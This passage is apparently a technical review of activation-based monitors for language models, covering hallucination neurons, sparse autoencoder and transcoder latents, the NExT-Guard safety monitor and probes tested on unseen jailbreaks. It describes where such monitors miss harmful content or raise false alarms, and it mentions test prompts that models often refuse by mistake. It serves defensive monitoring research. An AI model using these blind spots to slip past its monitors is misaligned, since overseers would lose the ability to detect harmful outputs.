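In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination in six open models. They sampled ten responses to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer. The researchers then averaged each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

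An L1-penalised classifier learned to distinguish the answer tokens in wrong answers from all other tokens, including the answer tokens in right answers. This contrast discourages it from choosing neurons that respond to factual claims in general or to ordinary phrasing. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. The classifier used about 0.002% of all neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or roughly nine, and about 160 neurons in Mistral 7B.

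On new TriviaQA questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Classifiers using the selected neurons were also more accurate on biomedical questions, at 66% to 76% compared with 53% to 67% for random neurons. On questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama 3.3 70B to 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

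Nine neurons that detect wrong answers 70% of the time are not yet a practical monitor. The detection results compare them with random neurons, which are a weak baseline, and not with a residual-stream probe. The method also needs a second language model to locate the answer tokens in every response it checks, which uses much of the compute that an activation monitor is meant to save. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly so that silencing the selected neurons would not damage the model, so a builder who cared only about detection might choose a different set.

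Vaddi and Vaddi then tested whether such neurons work across subjects. They trained L1-penalised classifiers on six kinds of task in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every classifier on every task. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. Legal and science questions were a partial exception, since classifiers trained on either subject scored about 0.7 on the other. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually gave right answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones.

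This result may not contradict the biomedical one, because Vaddi and Vaddi changed the type of task as well as the subject. In their financial task the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in their code task it judges whether a function has a security flaw. Errors on these tasks are misclassifications rather than invented facts, and it would be surprising if the same few neurons predicted both. The biomedical test still used factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi also tested only neuron classifiers, so their results don't show whether a residual-stream probe would have transferred any better. Some of their test sets were very small, with as few as 26 examples.

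### Random neurons do nearly as well

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tried to predict a hallucination before the model has written anything, from activations at the last token of the prompt. They ranked neurons by class difference, multiplied by the length of v_i, on 8,000 factual prompts for each of three models. They kept as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, about 4,000, and compared them with other sets of the same size. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on held-out prompts from the same collection:

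| What the probe reads | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons (mean of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random sets beat the selected ones in all three models. A random draw of 4,000 neurons contains about 40 from the best 1%, and it probably has fewer near-duplicates than a list of the top-scoring neurons.

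In a simple model, many weak neurons can separate two classes as well as a few strong ones. Suppose that each neuron's mean activation differs between the classes by d standard deviations, and that the noise is independent across neurons. Summing the activations of k neurons then gives an AUROC of Φ(d√k/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Four neurons with d = 0.5 reach 0.76, and so do 100 neurons with d = 0.1. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the gains from adding neurons level off, but choosing good neurons should still matter most when k is small.

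That is roughly what Derogar Odolou and colleagues found. They kept the neuron ranking from the first collection and trained new classifiers on two others. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256 neurons, and by the most at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never appeared in Qwen.

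The study gives less support to the idea that neurons are better than the residual stream. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons outscored one on the last layer's residual stream, but the last layer is often not the best one to read. When the researchers gave the residual probe its best layer and used a small neural network as the classifier for both, the neurons' lead on TriviaQA was at most 0.01. On TruthfulQA, the neurons were ahead in two models and behind in one, with differences no larger than the variation between test folds.

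Their features also mix neuron activations with linear readings of the residual stream. Each feature is a neuron's activation minus the value of its gate before the nonlinearity, and that gate value is a weighted sum of the residual stream (after normalisation). Several thousand randomly chosen features therefore include several thousand random linear readings of the stream, so it's not very surprising that they hold about as much information as the stream itself.

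Vankadaru and colleagues had found a similar pattern two months earlier, in July 2026. They tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, with probes that read one layer's neurons around the point where the answer begins. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.767 to 0.863. Ranking neurons by their individual AUROC helped only below about 50 neurons, and by about 300, randomly chosen neurons did as well. Probes on 500 random neurons outperformed probes on the full layer of 11,008 or 14,336, probably because the larger probes overfitted.

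The headline figures need careful reading because they pool four question sets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75% of the questions wrong in one set and 7% in another. Calculated from the paper's counts, a detector that identified only which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.76 for this model, almost the same as the probe's 0.767. On each of the two sets of exam questions, the detectors for PMC-LLaMA reached only 0.60 and 0.59. For Llama 3.1 8B, identifying the question set would give 0.67, compared with the probe's 0.863, so the probe clearly detected more than the question set. Random neurons may have succeeded partly because the question formats are easy to tell apart.

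Even a monitor that matched the Llama result would raise many false alarms. At the threshold that caught half of the hallucinations, 58% of the flagged answers were hallucinations. Since 21% of all answers were hallucinated, that threshold also flagged about 9% of the correct answers, nearly a hundred times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their jailbreak classifiers.

All four studies concern hallucination rather than harm or deception. A model that hallucinates may have no internal sign that its answer is false, whereas a model that lies presumably represents the truth somewhere, and a harmful request is often recognizable from its wording. Poor results on hallucination therefore don't rule out good ones on harm. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separated harmful from harmless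 prompts in XSTest, where many safe prompts are written to sound dangerous. The neuron's AUROC was comparable to that of Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, with higher recall (0.950 against 0.834) and lower precision (0.848 against 0.949).

### Sparse circuits and good alarms

Other research has made neurons look more attractive to people who want to understand models. Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, studied circuits, which are small sets of a model's units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B receives the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to give "have" a higher probability than "has".

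They estimated how much each unit affects the difference between the two verbs' scores and kept the units with the largest effects. Then they replaced every other unit's activation with its average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also replaced only the chosen units' activations with their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. They picked the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

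About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect results on both checks, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. This result depended on reading the neurons themselves, before the down-projection. With an older method of estimating effects, circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output had to be about 100 times larger. Each neuron writes to many output coordinates, so a computation that involves a few neurons looks widely spread when read from the output. Earlier comparisons often used the output coordinates as their baseline, which made learned dictionaries look better than they were.

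This is good evidence that the model computes verb agreement with relatively few neurons, but it doesn't by itself show that neurons are useful for monitoring. A monitor needs neurons whose activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not they affect the answer. A neuron that is essential to writing any answer may be equally active on both kinds of request, which would make it useless to a monitor. The test also covered only one grammatical property in sentences built from templates, while a monitor has to recognise harm across many subjects and phrasings.

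The hallucination studies contain direct evidence that neurons can help detect hallucinations without causing them. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero, the rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Vankadaru and colleagues found that changing their selected neurons affected the models' answers only slightly more than changing random ones, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

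### Dictionary latents that copy neurons

If neurons are already a sparse basis, a learned dictionary might partly rediscover them. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A neuron has the same two parts. In a gated MLP, large positive and large negative activations of the same neuron respond to different inputs, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. (The contribution measure would merge the two.)

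They counted a latent as a near copy if both its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, near copies made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. The near copies were active far more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity at that depth. Their share of activity was lower when averaged over the second half of a model's layers, between 14% and 59% across the 13 transcoders, and usually lower still in the first half.

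Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random seed within each pair, and counted the latents that appeared in both. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

| Dictionary size | Latents that recur | Near copies of neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
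| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the near copies recurred in the largest dictionary, compared with about 1% of the other latents. Making the dictionary 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number that recurred. Many of the other latents had stayed close to their random starting directions during training, which helps explain why a new seed produced different ones.

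The result is much weaker for transcoders that use JumpReLU, a rule that gives each latent its own learned threshold. In one with 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were near copies of neurons, so at least four-fifths of the stable latents were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest. Most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU, so builders should not assume that a stable latent in a downloaded dictionary is a copy of a neuron.

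### What this means for paying for a dictionary

The most relevant test for a monitor is whether a few latents classify text better than a few neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, language and code, with nine combinations of model and transcoder. They ranked units by how much their activations differed between classes and fitted an L1-penalised classifier to the top k. Neurons had the higher mean AUROC in every combination, by 0.03 to 0.07 with one unit and by 0.01 to 0.03 with 16. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task on the test data, which inflates the scores of both neurons and latents.

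Transcoders were better than neurons at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single latent reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, against 0.85 to 0.89 for the best single neuron. With eight units, neurons did almost as well. But for 76% of the word pairs, the text that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the pair, which was never true for the chosen neuron. The neurons responded to correlated signals that were good enough for the test. A text search could find word pairs with almost no compute, but the result suggests that a dictionary may help with other narrow, rare concepts.

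A dictionary can also separate meanings that several neurons share. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings became active, and no single neuron stood for the colour. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red.

A latent that nearly copies a neuron adds much less. It typically activates about a third as often as the neuron, and only in some of the same contexts, so it acts rather like the neuron with a stricter threshold, which a builder can set directly. When an AI judge matched texts to the units they activated, it did about as well with neurons as with latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons across the whole range. An alarm based on a single neuron should therefore respond only near the top of that neuron's range.

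Instability across seeds is a smaller problem for detection than for maintenance. The dictionary is fixed once training ends, so an arbitrary latent that separates harmful from harmless texts will keep doing so on similar data. But a builder who retrains the dictionary may not find that latent again, and would then have to choose and interpret a new one. Reading neurons avoids this problem as long as the model stays the same.

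For a monitor that reads one of the later MLPs, it therefore makes sense to try a k-sparse probe on neurons before training a transcoder. The argument is weaker for a dictionary trained on the residual stream, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test. The stream has no privileged basis, so it has no predefined units that the dictionary's features could duplicate.

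## Monitors that read a learned dictionary

A dictionary helps a monitor only if some of its latents match the concept the monitor is meant to detect. Whether any do depends on the dictionary's training objective.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its latents

The encoder's latents f are nearly all zero on any one token. A second half of the network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the residual vector r from them:

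r̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each latent i has a fixed direction d_i, and f_i sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts both halves so that r̂ comes close to r with few active latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, minimised

‖r − r̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is an L1 penalty, which here pushes latents rather than classifier weights to zero. Training also fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the network could halve every latent and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser.

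The L1 penalty makes the readings too low. Suppose only one latent is active, with true strength a and reading f. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so the reading is low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 reads as zero. A monitor can correct for a constant offset by lowering its threshold, but it can't recover a weak signal that the encoder has set to zero.

TopK and JumpReLU, which some transcoders also use, avoid this by leaving the surviving latents at full strength. TopK keeps only the k largest values of z_i, the encoder's output for latent i before the nonlinearity, so training needs only the reconstruction loss. JumpReLU keeps every z_i above that latent's own threshold, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) found that JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's residual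 stream at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity.

The choice between JumpReLU and TopK matters more for a monitor than that small difference suggests, because it determines how many latents the monitor must compute. A JumpReLU latent depends only on its own encoder row, offset and threshold, so a monitor that uses 32 latents can compute only those 32. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so the monitor must compute all of them to find out whether the ones it uses are kept.

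TopK also makes a latent's output depend on what else is in the text. Suppose k is 2, a harm latent has z = 2, and the two strongest other latents have 3 and 2.5. The harm latent outputs 0. If the others had 1.8 and 1.5, it would output 2, with the same evidence of harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this rank interference. In TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they found that latents that missed a token they should have caught usually had positive scores but were outranked. A builder can replace TopK with a fixed threshold, but the latents won't behave exactly as they did in training.

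### A few chosen latents or a classifier on many

The simplest dictionary monitor uses a few latents and little or no classifier training. One way to find these latents is to search their descriptions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had a language model read texts that activate a latent and write a one-line description of it. The model then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts, and they scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In principle, a builder could search the descriptions for "weapons" and have a monitor without labelled examples.

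Descriptions are an unreliable basis for an alarm, though. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the one described as legal terms and court case references scored 0.19. That latent would probably be a poor detector of legal text. It is safer to choose latents by how differently they activate on labelled harmful and harmless texts, and to use the descriptions as a check.

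The other approach fits a classifier on hundreds or thousands of latents. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) did this to label each token of a conversation with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. For each of two small Gemma 3 models, they took 150 latents from each of the last ten layers and trained small sequence models on the 1,500 values. Because the dictionaries use JumpReLU, the monitor for the 4-billion-parameter model needs only 3.84 million encoder parameters, compared with 839 million for the ten full SAEs.

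The selection rule had a large effect on their results. On the larger model, they first kept the latents with the highest total activation, a rule that needs no labels. With those latents, one of their classifiers had an F1 score of 87.4. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over topics and multiplied by 100.) When they instead kept the latents whose activation differed most between topics, relative to the variation within a topic, the same classifier scored 96.4. The gap was wider on text that Gemma had written, where the share of tokens labelled with a topic the user had asked for rose from 69% to 95%.

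Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, offer a possible reason. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. Choosing latents by total activation may therefore fill the list with near-duplicates that are active on all kinds of text.

A classifier on many latents needs labels and is harder to interpret, which removes part of the dictionary's appeal. Mallagundla and Patel also found that their classifiers were about as accurate on raw residual vectors, without the SAE.

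### Why the maximum suits latents

Most dictionary monitors need to pool each latent's activations across tokens, at least while choosing latents, because the labels describe whole texts. Taking the maximum works well because a latent is never negative and is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the feature appeared anywhere and how strongly. Adding a thousand tokens on other subjects doesn't change the maximum, as long as the latent stays at zero on them.

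A residual coordinate has some positive or negative value on nearly every token, so its maximum over a text grows with the text's length. If the values were independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum would be about 2.5 over 100 tokens and 3.9 over 10,000. A harmful passage that raised the coordinate by 1 would be hard to distinguish from a longer harmless text. The maximum also misses any signal that makes the coordinate more negative.

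Max-pooling causes a worse problem when a concept lies along a combination of coordinates. Suppose a monitor must detect the direction (1, −1). A harmless text has tokens at (3, 3) and (0, 0), and a harmful text has tokens at (3, 3) and (3, 0). The maximum of each coordinate is 3 in both texts, so the pooled vectors are identical and no classifier can separate them. A latent that reads the direction (1, −1) with a threshold of 1 is 0 on both tokens of the harmless text but reaches 3 on the second token of the harmful one.

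The latent works because it combines the coordinates before taking the maximum over tokens. A residual probe that scores each token and then takes the highest score, such as the MultiMax probe for Gemini, does the same. Taking the maximum of each residual coordinate before combining them works badly. With latents, a builder can take each one's maximum before knowing which latents matter, and so can rank a whole dictionary using only text-level labels.

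### NExT-Guard

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a monitor of the simple kind, meant to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. The monitor needs labels only on whole texts, whereas other token-by-token safeguards learn from labels on individual tokens, which are expensive to collect.

Fang and colleagues start with a set of safe and unsafe conversations and record each latent's maximum in each of them. They then give latent j the score

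s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those maxima in each class. Dividing by the spread favours latents that respond consistently. For example, a latent with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on unsafe texts, and 0.5 and 0.5 on safe ones, scores 3.5/2.5 = 1.4. Another with 6 and 9 on unsafe texts, and 1 and 1 on safe ones, scores only 5/10 = 0.5, although its means are further apart.

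They usually keep the 32 latents with the highest scores. As the answer appears, each token t gets the risk score

c_t = Σ_j s_j f_j(t)

and the system stops the answer when c_t exceeds a threshold. If the two latents above read 3 and 2 on some token, they contribute 1.4·3 + 0.5·2 = 5.2.

As with neurons ranked one at a time, several of the 32 latents may respond to the same word, so that word is counted several times. The selection also uses the whole text, while the alarm scores each token separately, so two latents that reliably appear in harmful texts, but on different tokens, are never added together. A more elaborate version, a random forest trained on 10,000 latents, still did slightly worse on average.

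The monitor reads the activations of Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model that its developers had already fine-tuned to classify harmful text. The table compares the monitor's F1 scores for harmful texts with those of two versions of Qwen3Guard, one that reads the complete text and one trained on labelled tokens.

| Test set | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard 8B, complete text | Qwen3Guard 8B, token by token |
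|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 88.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 88.8 | 63.2 | 61.7 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 81.2 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 82.9 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

NExT-Guard has the highest average of the safeguards tested, at 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses. But its lead on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two response sets it averages 82.1, against 85.0 for the model it reads. Every other safeguard scored below 64 on SafeRLHF, which suggests that the dataset's labels follow a different definition of unsafe from the one in their policies. Fang and colleagues chose their latents using the training portions of existing safety datasets, so their monitor may have had a chance to learn how such datasets are labeled. The SimpleSafetyTests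 score is little evidence of how often the monitor raises false alarms, because all the prompts in that set are harmful and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100.

F1 scores also don't measure how well the monitor would perform at the low false positive rates needed for real traffic. If half the texts are harmful and precision equals recall, a monitor with an F1 of 84.3 flags about 16% of harmless texts.

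Fang and colleagues also checked when the monitor interrupts. Human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses where the harmful part was easy to locate. The distribution of NExT-Guard's interruptions was close to that of the marked tokens, while two safeguards trained on token labels tended to interrupt too early. This is encouraging, although the distributions can match even if individual interruptions come at the wrong tokens.

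On three of the datasets, reading from layer 18, halfway through the model, instead of layer 9 raised F1 by about 20 points on average. Layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. Layer 9 probably did worse because the early layers are still combining the meanings of individual words, so the model hasn't yet computed the judgement that the dictionary needs to extract.

In the same test, the middle and late layers of Qwen3 8B without safety fine-tuning gave F1 scores of 80 to 85. A monitor could therefore read the answering model itself, without running Qwen3Guard beside it.

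The dictionary's own contribution is harder to judge, because Fang and colleagues didn't train a plain residual probe on the same layers. They call the method training-free because it can use public dictionaries made for the base model, but when describing the main experiments they mention training an SAE on Qwen3Guard.

### Missing and misplaced concepts

An SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, and a dictionary monitor may be unable to detect what the reconstruction leaves out. This is a particular risk for rare concepts. Omitting a feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to the average squared error, so giving it a latent barely reduces the training loss. Many of the things a safety monitor is meant to detect are rare in ordinary text. If the dictionary has no latent for a class of weapon, a monitor that relies on a few chosen latents will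 miss requests about it, even though a residual probe might find the direction from labelled examples.

Reconstruction can cause false alarms too. The SAE has to reconstruct an unfamiliar vector from the latents it has, so a harmless but unusual text may activate the nearest harmful-looking latent. This is a bigger risk with TopK, which keeps weakly active latents whenever few are strongly active.

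As Zhang and Wang argue, a dictionary with too few latents has to leave out or merge concepts, while one with too many contains duplicates and latents that never activate. If a monitor for explosives read a latent that merges explosives with fireworks, it would raise false alarms about fireworks.

Even a latent that looks right may represent a neighbouring concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, testing them on the first letter of each token because the correct answer is never in doubt. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "b near the start". A written rule for it scored an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens and 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.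 A monitor could likewise do well on a test set that resembles its training data but raise many false alarms elsewhere.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A monitor that used only the first would miss every token that starts with a capital "L". This is fairly easy to fix because both latents look relevant, so a builder can include both. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by checking whether a k-sparse probe improves markedly with one more latent.

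Absorption is more troublesome because the gap is hard to see. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction included a small component of "starts with S". Switching this latent off affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but not after they removed that component, so the "short" latent was representing the first letter in place of the general one.

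Sparsity training favors merging the two features into one latent. If the features are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct their sum with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same sum with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. TopK also favors merging, because using one latent instead of two frees one of the k places.

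Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model. One feature was active on 25% of inputs, and a second was active on 5%, always together with the first. The SAE learned a latent for the first feature that switched off whenever the second appeared. That latent misses a fifth of the cases it should catch, all of them inputs where the second feature is also active.

In a monitor, a latent for "requests about weapons" might activate on most such requests but not on those about nerve agents, which have their own latent. The texts that most strongly activate the general latent would not reveal this gap, and the misses would barely lower its score on a test set with few nerve-agent requests. Chanin and colleagues found such absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. First-letter latents tended to have few false positives but many misses in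 very sparse dictionaries, and many false positives but few misses in denser ones.

Adding the absorbing latents to the monitor only partly solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that most of them represented single words or stems. Each accounted for about 1% of the general latent's misses, and together they accounted for 50% to 71%, so a builder would need dozens to catch most of the misses. About half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with the letter, so including them would prevent some misses but add false alarms. Probably the best argument for using a classifier trained on many latents is that it can learn which ones catch enough misses to justify their false alarms.

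### Massive activations

In many models, a few residual coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one, largely regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can give poor dictionaries excellent scores. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lay along a single direction.

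The usual measure of an SAE's quality is the share of variance it explains. If one direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share of everything else

In Qwen2.5 7B, everything else makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of that unexplained, yet their reported figure for total variance explained was 99.96%. A builder who chose a dictionary by the total figure could easily end up with one that had lost much of the content the monitor needs.

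Reconstructing the dominant direction also uses up latents. On tokens with massive activations, TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents for this, so a harm latent has little chance of being active on such a token. This should rarely matter in Llama 3.1 8B, because the extreme values are mainly at the first position, before the text has any content.

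The latents that reconstruct the dominant direction can be strongly active whatever the text is about. If the unsafe examples happen to contain more of the tokens that trigger these latents, perhaps because of formatting, one of them could get a high class-difference score and be wrongly selected as a sign of harm. Fang and colleagues sensibly left the chat format's special tokens out of their texts, partly because such tokens often have extreme activations.

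Delisle and Tan's fix is to subtract the dominant direction from the activation before it enters the SAE, then add the direction back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the reconstruction error on the rest of the activation by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

The benefit for classification was much smaller. Delisle and Tan trained probes on sentiment, news topics and emotions, using the mean of each latent over up to 64 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over four tasks, in percent:

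| Model | 20 latents, standard SAE | 20 latents, repaired SAE | 100 latents, standard SAE | 100 latents, repaired SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 78.8 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

With 20 latents, the repair changed the average by less than one point in every model, even in Qwen2.5 7B, where it had improved the reconstruction most. Using 100 latents instead of 20 helped far more. The tasks concern common properties of text, which even a damaged dictionary may represent well, so the repair might matter more for a rare kind of harm. The repair also made more difference in some models when the probe read only the last token, raising accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia 160M and from 67.7% to 69.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Delisle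 and Tan didn't test probes that take the maximum over tokens, and one extreme token can affect a maximum much more than a mean.

Builders who download a dictionary may not have this problem. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the reported error. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the reported error on unfiltered text, but only about 3% higher once Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8% of activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training.

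## Direct comparisons on harmful requests and other moderation tasks

During 2024 and 2025, six research groups each trained probes on a dictionary's latents and on raw residual-stream activations, using the same labelled texts for both. Their conclusions conflict. Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders partly because of its own results, while the Japanese technology company Rakuten put a dictionary monitor into production because of another group's findings.

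Anthropic published the earliest comparison in October 2024, as preliminary results. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained logistic regressions on synthetic prompts to recognise questions about biological weapons, using the middle layer of a small research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they took each latent's maximum over the prompt, latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on other synthetic prompts. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Latents had the clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On these prompts, latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This suggested that latents might work better on unfamiliar text, and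 most later studies tested that idea.

### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

The idea is plausible because a probe on a few latents can pick up fewer accidental correlations than a residual probe with thousands of weights. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

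The training set contained 4,046 examples, combining harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and these were labeled harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. Some harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, contained harmful-looking text. The shifted test set contained 3,850 examples from other datasets, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

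The residual probe was almost perfect on everything, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent didn't fit even the training data well. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 latents separated familiar texts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap. Retraining it from scratch on chat data, restarting some of its latents, or adding the probe's prompts to its training data made no clear further difference.

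One more test helps to locate the problem. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction r̂ instead of on r. Since r̂ is a sum of latents times their directions, such a probe is a weighted sum of all the latents:

w·r̂ = w·b_dec + Σ_i f_i (w·d_i)

It isn't restricted to a few latents, so a lower score points to something that the dictionary lost or distorted.

| Texts | AUROC of residual probe | Loss on reconstruction, public SAE | Loss on reconstruction, chat-tuned SAE |
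|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New texts of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Other datasets, unseen jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On the shifted set, the residual probe ranks a harmless text above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on the public dictionary's reconstruction. The gap may arise because familiar texts contain several redundant cues, so losing one does little damage, while a new jailbreak leaves fewer intact. Dictionaries also tend to work worse on unfamiliar text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that reconstruction error is often larger on texts unlike the training data, and that adding typos to GPT-2's input activated spurious latents.

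Latents could at best tie on this test, because the residual probe scored 0.999. Smith and colleagues had also used latents to find and remove formatting cues from the training data, which probably helped the residual probe too. Harmful intent may also be unusually easy to detect with a linear probe. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for it in all 12 models tested, and 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit the direction.

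### 113 tasks and a quiver of arrows

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had published a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covering 113 two-way classification tasks. They read the activations at the last token of each text, mostly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. On raw activations they tried five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. On latents they used logistic regression, restricted to the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes.

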